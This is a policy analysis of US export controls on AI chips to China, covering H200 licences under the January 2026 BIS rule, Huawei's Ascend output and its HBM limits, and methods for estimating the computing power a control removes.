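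Offering H200 chips to China may have diverted stock from US customers. Sellers reportedly offered the chips to Chinese firms for about $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets, and some US customers might have bought at the lower price. Other US customers could apparently already get them for $17,000 to $19,000. The cost of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, which suggests that companies still had plenty of use for the chip. Under IFP's strict standard, exports divert stock if even one US customer would have paid the Chinese price. Only Nvidia's private order and price data could show whether such a customer existed.

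### The shortage test in the January 2026 rule

IFP designed its method to fill a gap in the H200 licensing policy, which does not explain how to measure whether exports divert foundry capacity from American users. Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2026, an applicant must certify, with supporting data, that its exports will not delay any order for its advanced chips from customers in the United States who will use them there. It must also certify that the exports will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. An application without these certifications, or a commitment to provide them before export, goes back to a presumption of denial. BIS can check the claims by any method it considers appropriate.

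The wording is broad. "Advanced-node" chips include those in phones and gaming cards as well as AI accelerators, so an H200 sale that delayed a shipment of gaming cards to American shops would fail the test. The clause on foundry capacity is less clear about HBM, which memory makers produce in their own fabs as their own product. The clause on delays covers a memory shortage more plainly, because Nvidia's American customers would wait longer for B200s if the HBM for those chips went into H200s for China. Representative John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House China committee, reached that conclusion within days and argued in a letter to the commerce secretary that scarce DRAM should limit the number of licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

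An exporter can answer only some of the questions the test raises. Nvidia knows its own backlog, but only TSMC knows which customer would get the wafers if Nvidia gave them up. IFP therefore advised BIS to ask TSMC and the HBM makers directly about their capacity and other orders.

A test of this kind also weakens as the shortage eases, because once TSMC and the memory makers have capacity to spare, an exporter can truthfully certify that no American customer will wait longer. The ban on selling HBM to China as a separate part, however, applies no matter how much HBM the world produces.

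### What became of the H200 licences

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* puts Tencent's share at 150,000 and Alibaba's at 75,000. The totals do not separate the other 2.5 million chips into those BIS rejected because of the shortage, those it rejected for another reason and those it had yet to decide on.

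The approvals seem to conflict with the test, since wafers, HBM and packaging were all sold out at the time. Nvidia, though, may have been able to fill its orders from existing stock. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists approvals for AMD to sell about 75,000 chips each to DiDi and to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. That leaves at most about 655,000 for Nvidia, fewer than it reportedly had in stock before the rule took effect.

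AMD's approvals are harder to explain. IFP estimated that the rule's cap, half of US sales of the same model, would allow about 787,500 H200s but only 29,600 of AMD's MI325X. BIS approved 225,000 for those three buyers, roughly eight times as many. AMD may have sold far more in the United States than outsiders could count, or BIS may have approved quantities that AMD could ship only if its American sales grew.

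Few of the chips reached mainland China. About ten companies had clearance by May, but none had received any chips, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

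By then the main obstacle was Beijing. Tang and Tran noted in February that Chinese regulators had reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips in a 70:30 ratio to get approval for foreign ones. Each buyer also had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without import approval in early November (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). On the mainland, the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan ($900,000). The chips in Hong Kong would contain 3.6 million HBM stacks, enough for 450,000 B200s. Many of the chips probably came from Nvidia's old stock, but any that it built in 2026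 used scarce memory for accelerators that nobody was running.

On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there in the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure may include Hopper products other than the H200. Even if all the sales were H200s, at $27,000 each they would amount to only about 89,000 chips, whereas the reported stockpile of 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Either Nvidia still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, or it recorded the sales in another quarter, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

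The shortage test does not apply to chips that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules. The combined list price is above $35 billion. Those cards also need logic wafers and memory, but Nvidia doesn't have to certify that American customers can spare them.

In early December, House committees were investigating Nvidia and the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China. They had arranged to interview Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December, according to WSVN's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. The January rule remained in force, so Nvidia could still apply for new licences.

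## Finding the input that limits China's chip output

The input that limits the world's output of AI chips may not be the one that limits China's. Huawei cannot lawfully buy wafers from TSMC or HBM from the three big memory makers, so it would gain little if they expanded. It depends instead on logic dies from SMIC, memory from Chinese makers, smuggled parts and the stocks it built up before the controls took effect. A country in this position can have plenty of an input that is scarce elsewhere, or run out of one that other buyers can get.

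### The calculation

An analyst can find the limiting input for a given chip in four steps.

1. List the inputs: logic dies, memory and packaging.
2. For each input, estimate the stock at the start of the year and add what the country will make, import or smuggle during it. Leave out whatever other products and other firms will use, and whatever will fail in production.
3. Divide the remainder by the amount that each chip needs.
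4. Take the smallest result. It is the most chips the country can make, and the input that produced it is the binding stage.

In symbols, if Sᵢ is the stock of input i, Fᵢ the year's flow, uᵢ the usable share and aᵢ the amount per chip, then

chips per year = the smallest of uᵢ(Sᵢ + Fᵢ)/aᵢ.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses a related method for the world market. It estimates how much of each component the industry makes in a quarter, then works out from chip sales how much of that supply each company has used. It also allows for delay, since a chip sold in December contains memory made weeks earlier.

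The delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator matters most when supply is growing fast. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and would devote 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes a delay of five months, so accelerators finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If its capacity grew steadily, CXMT started fewer than 10,000 HBM wafers a month on average in that period, and an analyst who used the end-of-2026 figure would overstate the supply about threefold.

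### Huawei's Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator in 2025, contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, in breach of US controls, and that China had bought 13 million foreign HBM stacks, mostly before the December 2024 ban took effect. The dies were enough for 1.45 million 910Cs (2.9 million ÷ 2) and the HBM for 1.6 million (13 million ÷ 8), so logic dies would have limited output from these supplies alone.

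With SMIC's production added, memory replaced dies as the limit. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, an older model with one die and four memory stacks. That would add about 2.5 million dies, bringing the total to 5.4 million, enough for 2.7 million 910Cs, but the foreign memory was still enough for only 1.6 million.

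They forecast a much wider gap for 2026. They expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, which would leave Huawei with about 2 million stacks from CXMT.

| Input | Supply expected in 2026 | Needed per 910C | 910Cs possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | More than 10 million | 2 | More than 5 million |
| HBM stacks | About 2 million | 8 | About 250,000 |

Patel and colleagues gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and making 300,000 would take 2.4 million memory stacks. In either case, another logic die would not increase output, because Huawei would already have millions of dies with no memory to pair with them. Logic supply would have to fall by about 95 per cent before output fell.

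The forecast was weakest on the stockpile. Huawei's shipments for 2024 and 2025, as Patel and colleagues estimated them, would have contained only about 8 million of the 13 million stacks. Other Chinese firms bought some of the rest, and Huawei must have lost some in packaging. Epoch AI allowed for both by assuming that 80 per cent of the stockpile, or about 166 million gigabytes of memory, went to Huawei and that one package in five fails. On those assumptions, Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes by the end of 2025, leaving 45 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

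Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, five times the top of the earlier range. The estimate groups the chips by the source of their memory.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
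| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of these chips use HBM made in China, which is close to what Patel and colleagues forecast. The match is partly luck, since Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT with four larger stacks instead of eight. Epoch AI also describes its smuggling figures as highly speculative.

Shipment figures support the higher total. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that the market-research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026. That is already about twice the forecast for the whole year. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then designed a chip around it. Epoch AI's estimate may still be too high, because Huawei would have to ship another 930,000 chips in the second half to reach it.

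### Signs visible from outside

Huawei doesn't publish its stocks, so analysts also look for indirect signs of what it lacks.

Beijing's requests in trade talks are one such sign. In 2025 it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, and Patel and colleagues concluded that China also saw memory as its limit. However, a government may ask for what it thinks the other side will concede and keep quiet about what it needs most. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reported that export controls hardly came up during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said his side had taken national-security controls off the table. The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* reported that in November tariff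 cuts were still central to Beijing's aims. A foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* criticised the controls without naming any particular input.

In the same month as the summit, Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the outside price for HBM on the grey market, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. An analyst who relied on the talks would have concluded that the memory shortage was over, but the grey-market prices are stronger evidence because a firm with more memory than it can use has no reason to pay extra for it.

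HBM is scarce everywhere, which raises its price in China, but comparing the Chinese price with the outside price removes most of that effect. The remaining premium still includes the smugglers' profit and their payment for legal risk. Some buyers may also be paying for a newer generation of HBM when they could get enough of an older one. Logic dies have no equivalent price, because an Ascend die is of no use in anyone else's product, so a shortage of them would not show up on the grey market.

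The prices of finished accelerators are easier to observe but harder to interpret. Huawei raised the indicated price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 per cent. The Standard attributes the increases to the cost of HBM. But over the year to September, the price of the 910C rose 22 per cent, from about 90,000 yuan to 110,000, and the price of the 950PR rose 33 per cent, from 60,000 to 80,000. If the 950PR contains no HBM, the cost of HBM cannot directly explain its larger percentage rise. Buyers who could not get other Ascends may have turned to the 950PR, or its own parts may have become scarce.

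The clearest sign that memory limits output would be logic dies sitting unused for lack of it. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make more dies in 2025 than Huawei could package, but that was a forecast, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Dies may also sit unused because they are waiting their turn in a process that takes months, because they are faulty, or because Huawei is keeping them for a better generation of memory.

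CXMT's behaviour also suggests that advanced memory is in short supply. In October it was preparing to make HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's H200, even though as few as a fifth of its chips were usable. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that CXMT's customers could not get enough advanced memory to increase their output, The Standard reported. CXMT was giving up a good deal of profit to do this, since its main business had a gross margin of about 85 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). But state pressure to replace foreign memory could have led CXMT to make HBM3E even without an acute shortage.

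### What the Ascend 950 design shows

Huawei designed the Ascend 950 to save both memory and logic. The 950PR is meant for reading prompts, so it can use slower memory and leave the HBM for the 950DT. Huawei also shrank the logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to get more working dies from SMIC, because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Someone who looked only at die size would conclude that logic was scarce.

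The release order of the two versions is more informative, because both use the same logic die. Huawei began mass production of the 950PR in early 2026 and planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter. If logic dies were its only limit, Huawei would presumably put as many as possible into the 950DT, which sells for about three times as much. A shortage of HBM explains well why it instead planned to ship 750,000 of the cheaper 950PR.

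Delays in other parts of the system may be part of the explanation. According to Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани*, the 950DT training systems were still in testing in December, and large shipments were not due until the end of the year or early 2027. The article lists wafers, HBM and packaging as things buyers compete for, but doesn't say which is scarcest. Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

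Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed what memory the 950PR contains. Huawei calls it proprietary HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, because it has half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory and a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. Tom's Hardware says a card built on the 950PR carries 112 gigabytes of HBM, but adds that Huawei won't name its supplier and that no Chinese firm can yet make HBM in volume. If Huawei's label is accurate, the company has found HBM for several hundred thousand chips that the estimates above do not count, and memory limits output less than those estimates imply.

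### The case for logic as the limit

An official US estimate in 2025 put Huawei's output at about 200,000 AI chips that year. The HBM stockpile alone was enough for several times that number, so output this low would suggest a shortage of logic dies.

Patel and colleagues considered the figure "significantly off the mark". They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that less than a tenth of this capacity could supply more than a million Ascend dies. By their account, SMIC had given Ascends a small share of its capacity because phone processors were better business, and it could quickly increase that share. TSMC can still make processors for other Chinese phone companies, which reduces demand on SMIC.

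IDC's figures also contradict the official estimate, since they show Huawei shipping more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025 alone. But they don't show that SMIC made many of the dies, because Huawei also had dies from TSMC. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, thought that TSMC had made the great majority of the dies in 910Bs and 910Cs. Huawei's estimated shipments in 2024 and 2025 needed only about 2 million dies, well below the 2.9 million TSMC had supplied. The official estimate could therefore be far too low for Huawei's total output but roughly right for SMIC's contribution.

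The Ascend 950 is a better test of SMIC, because Huawei cannot use TSMC's older dies in it. A rough calculation shows how many wafers Huawei needed in 2026. If defects fall at random, the share of working dies is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent. The same defect rate gives a yield of about 18 per cent for the 910C's die and 35 per cent for the 950's. A wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones, so it produces about 14 or 50 that work.

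Epoch AI's mix of 1.5 million chips would then need about 11,000 wafers a month, even if Huawei had no TSMC dies left and a fifth of its packages failed. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 contributor article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, put Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity at 43 per cent, which would be about 26,000 of 60,000 wafers a month. On these figures, Huawei had more than twice the logic capacity it needed for Ascends.

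Phones could use up most of the difference. If Huawei made 50 million phone processors a year, an illustrative figure, the processors would take about 13,000 wafers a month at the same defect rate. That would leave 13,000 for Ascends, slightly more than the 11,000 they need. A yield one-quarter lower would make logic the limit unless Huawei made fewer phones. Patel and colleagues are probably right that SMIC has enough total capacity, but their argument depends on Huawei or Beijing prioritizing accelerators over phones.

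Competition for wafers does not show which input limits AI chip output either. The TMTPost article describes 15 Chinese AI chip companies crowding onto the same production line, and Tom's Hardware said Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips for 2026 depended on wafers that Huawei and phone makers also wanted. But SMIC can be full while accelerators are short of memory, because phone processors use its wafers and don't need HBM. The limit can also differ between companies. Cambricon, which has 11 per cent of SMIC's advanced capacity by TMTPost's figures, could run out of logic dies while Huawei runs out of HBM.

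The limiting input can differ even between two chips from one company. While HBM is short, an extra logic die adds nothing to Huawei's output of 910Cs or 950DTs. It might add half a 950PR, if Huawei can get enough of the slower memory that chip uses. The rise in the 950PR's price suggests that Huawei could not make as many as customers wanted, which may reflect a shortage of logic dies or ordinary DRAM. HBM is therefore the likely limit on China's best accelerators in 2026, but the evidence that it limits the total number of accelerators is weaker.

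### Packaging

Much less is known about packaging capacity. Neither Patel and colleagues nor Epoch AI estimated how many accelerators China's packaging lines could complete in a year, but past output gives a minimum. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, when its main chips all used HBM, and had enough memory for about 750,000 accelerators with HBM in 2026. Huawei should have been able to package that many in 2026, unless it had lost packaging capacity since 2025 or the new 950DT is much harder to package.

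China has also been packaging chips for longer than it has made advanced logic or HBM. Foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly and packaging to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Epoch AI counts packaging as a relative strength of Chinese industry, but it also estimates that a fifth of Ascend packages fail, and each failure can waste good dies and scarce memory.

"Packaging" can also mean stacking memory dies into HBM, which is separate from joining finished stacks to logic. According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT's HBM packaging plant in Shanghai is for stacking and is due by the end of 2026, with a reported capacity of about 30,000 units a month. A shortage of stacking capacity would reduce the supply of HBM, so an analyst should count it under memory.

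Packaging may become a tighter limit later. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations while SMIC's process improves only slightly, so Huawei will have to fit more or larger dies into each package. Larger packages can fail in more places, and each failure wastes more silicon.

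## Estimating the computing power a control removes

Forgone compute is the computing power a country would have obtained without a control, minus what it obtained under the control. Nobody can observe the first amount, and in China's case outsiders have to estimate the second as well. An analyst therefore needs a way to estimate computing power from supplies of parts, and has to apply it both to the supplies China had and to those it would have had without the control.

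### From memory wafers to H100-equivalents

When memory is the binding stage, the calculation starts with the wafers that memory makers devote to HBM and takes four steps.

1. Working memory dies = W × d × y₁
2. HBM stacks = working dies × y₂ ÷ h
3. Accelerators = stacks × y₃ ÷ k
4. H100-equivalents = accelerators × q

W is the number of wafers per year and d is the number of dies on each. A stack contains h dies and an accelerator contains k stacks. The last term, q, is the accelerator's arithmetic throughput divided by that of an H100. The yields y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the shares of dies, stacks and finished packages that work. Stack yield drops quickly with height because one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each die bonds properly 95 per cent of the time, y₂ is about 66 per cent (0.95⁸) for a stack of eight dies and 54 per cent (0.95¹²) for a stack of twelve.

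Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country starts 100,000 HBM wafers with 500 dies each, and 60 per cent of the dies work. It has 30 million working dies, which make about 2.5 million working stacks of eight dies each after losses in stacking. With four stacks per accelerator and a package yield of 80 per cent, it gets 500,000 accelerators. If each has half the throughput of an H100, the total is 250,000 H100-equivalents.

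Small errors in the yield estimates compound along the chain. An analyst who guessed 70 per cent for the dies, 97 per cent for each bond and 90 per cent for the packages would get 775,000 accelerators, 55 per cent too many, even though each guess is close. Assumptions about timing can matter even more. Epoch AI reports that its 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM would be four times as high without its assumptions about when CXMT's wafers become finished chips.

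Confusing one unit with another causes the largest errors. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) estimated that Chinese firms could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. It assumed eight stacks per accelerator and a package yield of 70 per cent. On those assumptions, 7 million stacks would supply 612,500 accelerators (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8), so the estimate works only if "dies" means finished stacks. Seven million single dies would make 875,000 stacks of eight dies each, enough for only about 77,000 accelerators at the same yield.

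Other estimates suggest that the literal reading, 7 million dies rather than stacks, may be nearer the truth. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei requires about 1.2 million Chinese stacks if a fifth of packages fail. An output of 7 million stacks would be far above both figures, while 875,000 is much closer to them. If the 7 million are dies, the figure of 600,000 accelerators is eight times too high.

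### Why the effects of two controls don't add up

Lifting a control raises output only until the next input runs short. The table shows how many accelerators, in millions, each input would allow in a hypothetical country.

| Controls in force | Memory | Logic | Packaging | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM only | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Fab tools only | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

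The HBM control alone removes 3 million accelerators, the tool control alone removes 2 million, and the two together remove 3 million. Adding the separate figures would give 5 million, which is more than the country could have made without the controls.

The order in which the controls are lifted also matters. With both in force, lifting only the tool control adds no accelerators, and lifting only the HBM control adds 1 million. Summing these two effects gives 1 million accelerators, a third of what the controls remove together. Analysts estimating forgone compute therefore have to specify which control they assume is lifted and which others stay in place.

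### What the HBM control removed in 2026

Patel and colleagues published two scenarios in September 2025 that allow a first estimate. If Huawei could pair every logic die with HBM, it would make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, it would make at most 300,000. A 910C performs about 752 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H100 about 989 trillion, so each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100. The difference of 4.7 million chips is therefore a loss of about 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

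They made the same comparison for 2025, when Huawei still had foreign HBM in stock. They expected it to ship 805,000 Ascend chips, compared with 1,175,000 if memory had not limited production. By these estimates, the control reduced Huawei's shipments by 370,000 chips in its first year, less than a tenth of the loss they expected in the second.

Five million is probably too high an estimate for 2026 without the HBM control. It requires at least 10 million logic dies. In the baseline, SMIC allocated at most 20,000 wafers a month to Ascends, so about 42 dies per wafer, roughly half, would have to work. At the defect rate that Epoch AI uses for illustration, only about 14 would. At that yield, 10 million dies would take almost all of the 60,000 advanced wafers a month that SMIC was expected to process, leaving almost none for phones or other designers.

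Memory might also have run short without any control. Five million 910Cs would have needed 40 million HBM stacks. Nvidia's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI puts at 5.9 million chips, needs about 47 million at eight stacks per chip. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, so Huawei could have obtained that many only by outbidding many of their customers.

A more cautious estimate starts from the 13,000 wafers a month that Huawei might have had left after making 50 million phone processors. At the same defect rate, these wafers would supply enough of the smaller dies for about 3.1 million Ascend 950DTs, after packaging failures. Those chips would need about 16 million HBM stacks, not much more than the 13 million that Chinese firms had bought before. A 950DT has about half the 8-bit throughput of an H100, so the total is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, compared with 3.8 million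 for 5 million 910Cs.

The next step is to subtract what Huawei made with the control in force. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. The table converts each part of that estimate to H100-equivalents using the chips' published speeds. The parts add up to 870,000 rather than 880,000 because of small differences in the specifications and rounding.

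| Chip and source of memory | Chips | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT, HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

On these figures, the HBM control removed between 0.7 million and 2.9 million H100-equivalents in 2026, before counting anything Chinese firms obtained in other ways. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what Huawei would have made without the control.

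### Why the forecast of 300,000 was too low

Epoch AI's estimate is 1.2 million chips higher than Patel and colleagues' upper forecast. The 950PR, which uses the slower memory they had dismissed, accounts for 750,000 of the difference. Another 430,000 chips use foreign HBM that they expected Huawei to run out of by the end of 2025. Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left enough of its foreign stockpile for about 150,000 of those 430,000 chips.

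Patel and colleagues left new smuggling out of their forecast, and it adds 80,000 chips. Together, these three sources exceed the gap by 60,000 chips because Epoch AI expects 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, fewer than the 300,000 in the forecast.

The forecast was therefore fairly accurate about the supply it covered, but it wrongly equated that supply with Huawei's total output. Its error was also smaller for computing power than for the number of chips. Three hundred thousand 910Cs would provide 230,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of Epoch AI's total, so the forecast was off by a factor of about four in computing power, compared with five in chips.

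Huawei can repeat only part of this output. The stockpile supported at least a third of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used it up by the end of the year. Huawei can keep making the 950PR as long as it can buy ordinary memory and find customers for a slower chip.

### Huawei's share of Nvidia's output

Many published figures are comparisons of Huawei with Nvidia, not estimates of the computing power a control removes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's 880,000 are just under 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent at most using the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has on average nearly seven times the throughput.

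*China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts Huawei's share at about 5 per cent in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027 in its high estimates. McGuire multiplied each chip's advertised performance by the number he expected each company to make.

| Chips made | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
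| Huawei, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3 per cent and falls to 1 per cent in 2027. McGuire took Nvidia's 2025 figure from a statement by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and assumed it would grow by 50 per cent a year. He also assumed that each new Nvidia chip would make up 20 per cent of production in its first year and 80 per cent in its second. For Huawei, he assumed production of only 910Cs in 2025, equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027.

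He called his high case very aggressive, but its 2025 figure matches Epoch AI's later estimate of 800,000 Ascends. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between his two cases. The two estimates of a 4 per cent share agree partly because his high case has larger numbers for both companies.

Huawei's share can fall even while its output grows, so a falling share doesn't mean that a control removes more computing power each year. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's output rises from about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 2 million in 2027, while its share falls by more than half. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a company that only doubles its output each year falls behind. These shares help judge how far behind China is, but they don't show how much of the gap a particular control caused.

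### How many times China's output is a million H200s?

In March 2026 IFP claimed that exports of up to a million H200s would give Chinese AI labs about four times the computing power that China could make at home that year. An H200 has the same arithmetic throughput as an H100, so the claim implies a domestic output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for domestic output is three and a half times as high. Much of the difference comes from which chips count as domestic.

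| What counts as Chinese output in 2026 | H100-equivalents | A million H200s as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All Ascends, as Epoch AI estimates them | 880,000 | 1.1 |
| Ascends with Chinese memory of any kind | 500,000 | 2 |
| 300,000 910Cs, the earlier forecast | 230,000 | 4.4 |
| Ascends with Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 8 |

IFP's ratio is close to the one implied by the earlier forecast, and IFP published its study before evidence emerged that Huawei was shipping far more. An estimate cited by Tang and Tran, which put the H200s at more than twice China's output of comparable accelerators, is closer to the second row. For a licensing decision in 2026, the first row is the best guide to how much the H200s would add, because a data centre can use an Ascend wherever its memory came from. The second row is more relevant to later years, when the stockpile is gone. Both multiples would be somewhat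 lower if the count included chips from Cambricon and other Chinese designers.

### Arithmetic or memory bandwidth

An H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's 8-bit throughput by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The 910C has no built-in support for the 8-bit format used in that calculation, so Epoch AI compares the two chips' 16-bit speeds instead, which favours the 910C. An H100 doubles its speed when a model uses 8-bit numbers and a 910C does not, so for such a model the 910C is worth 0.38 of an H100 rather than 0.76. Using the lower figure would reduce Huawei's total for 2026 by about 160,000 H100-equivalents.

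The comparison is different for memory bandwidth. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the specifications of the 910C and Nvidia's B300. The table compares them with Epoch AI's figures for the 950DT.

| Chips compared | Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic | Nvidia's advantage in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| B300 and 910C | 3.3 times (16-bit) | 2.5 times |
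| B300 and 950DT | 6.75 times (4-bit) | 2 times |
| H100 and 950DT | 2 times (8-bit) | None (the 950DT is about 20 per cent faster) |

Nvidia's lead in total output is also smaller in bandwidth than in arithmetic. Counting only Ascends with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts that lead in 2026 at nearly 200 times in arithmetic and 71 times in bandwidth. For all 1.5 million Ascends, the same specifications imply that Huawei ships 5 to 6 per cent of Nvidia's bandwidth and just under 4 per cent of its arithmetic.

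The choice of metric especially affects estimates of the HBM control. The 950PR supplies 44 per cent of Huawei's arithmetic capacity in 2026 but only about 31 per cent of its memory bandwidth. In the cautious case described above, where Huawei would have made 3.1 million 950DTs, the control removes about 45 per cent of Huawei's arithmetic capacity and nearly 70 per cent of its memory bandwidth. Counting only arithmetic treats the 950PR as a full replacement for a chip with HBM, which understates the control's effect on workloads that depend on fast memory.

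Arithmetic speed is the better measure for training and for reading prompts, and memory bandwidth is better for generating answers, so an estimate of forgone compute should preferably give both. Neither measure reflects the quality of the software or the links between chips. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100, although its specifications imply 76 per cent. Epoch AI adds that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends and had to return to Nvidia chips, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. An H100-equivalent made by Huawei may therefore be considerably less useful for training than one made by Nvidia.

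### Imports, smuggled chips and rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy an Ascend may import an Nvidia chip, buy a smuggled one or rent time on one abroad. The net effect of the control is therefore

net forgone compute = lost domestic output − extra imports − extra smuggled chips − extra rented computing power.

"Extra" means more than the country would have obtained in the same way without the control, so chips that Chinese firms would have smuggled anyway don't offset any of the loss. Smuggled HBM shouldn't be counted as extra either, because it is already inside the Ascends that Huawei made.

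Legal imports were small. Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market in its annual report for the 2026 financial year, according to Tom's Hardware. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described H200 shipments as highly uncertain and forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90 per cent of the high-end market. At least 20,000 H200s had reached the mainland by then, and Nvidia's reported Hopper sales for the following quarter were enough for at most 89,000. That gives roughly 20,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents.

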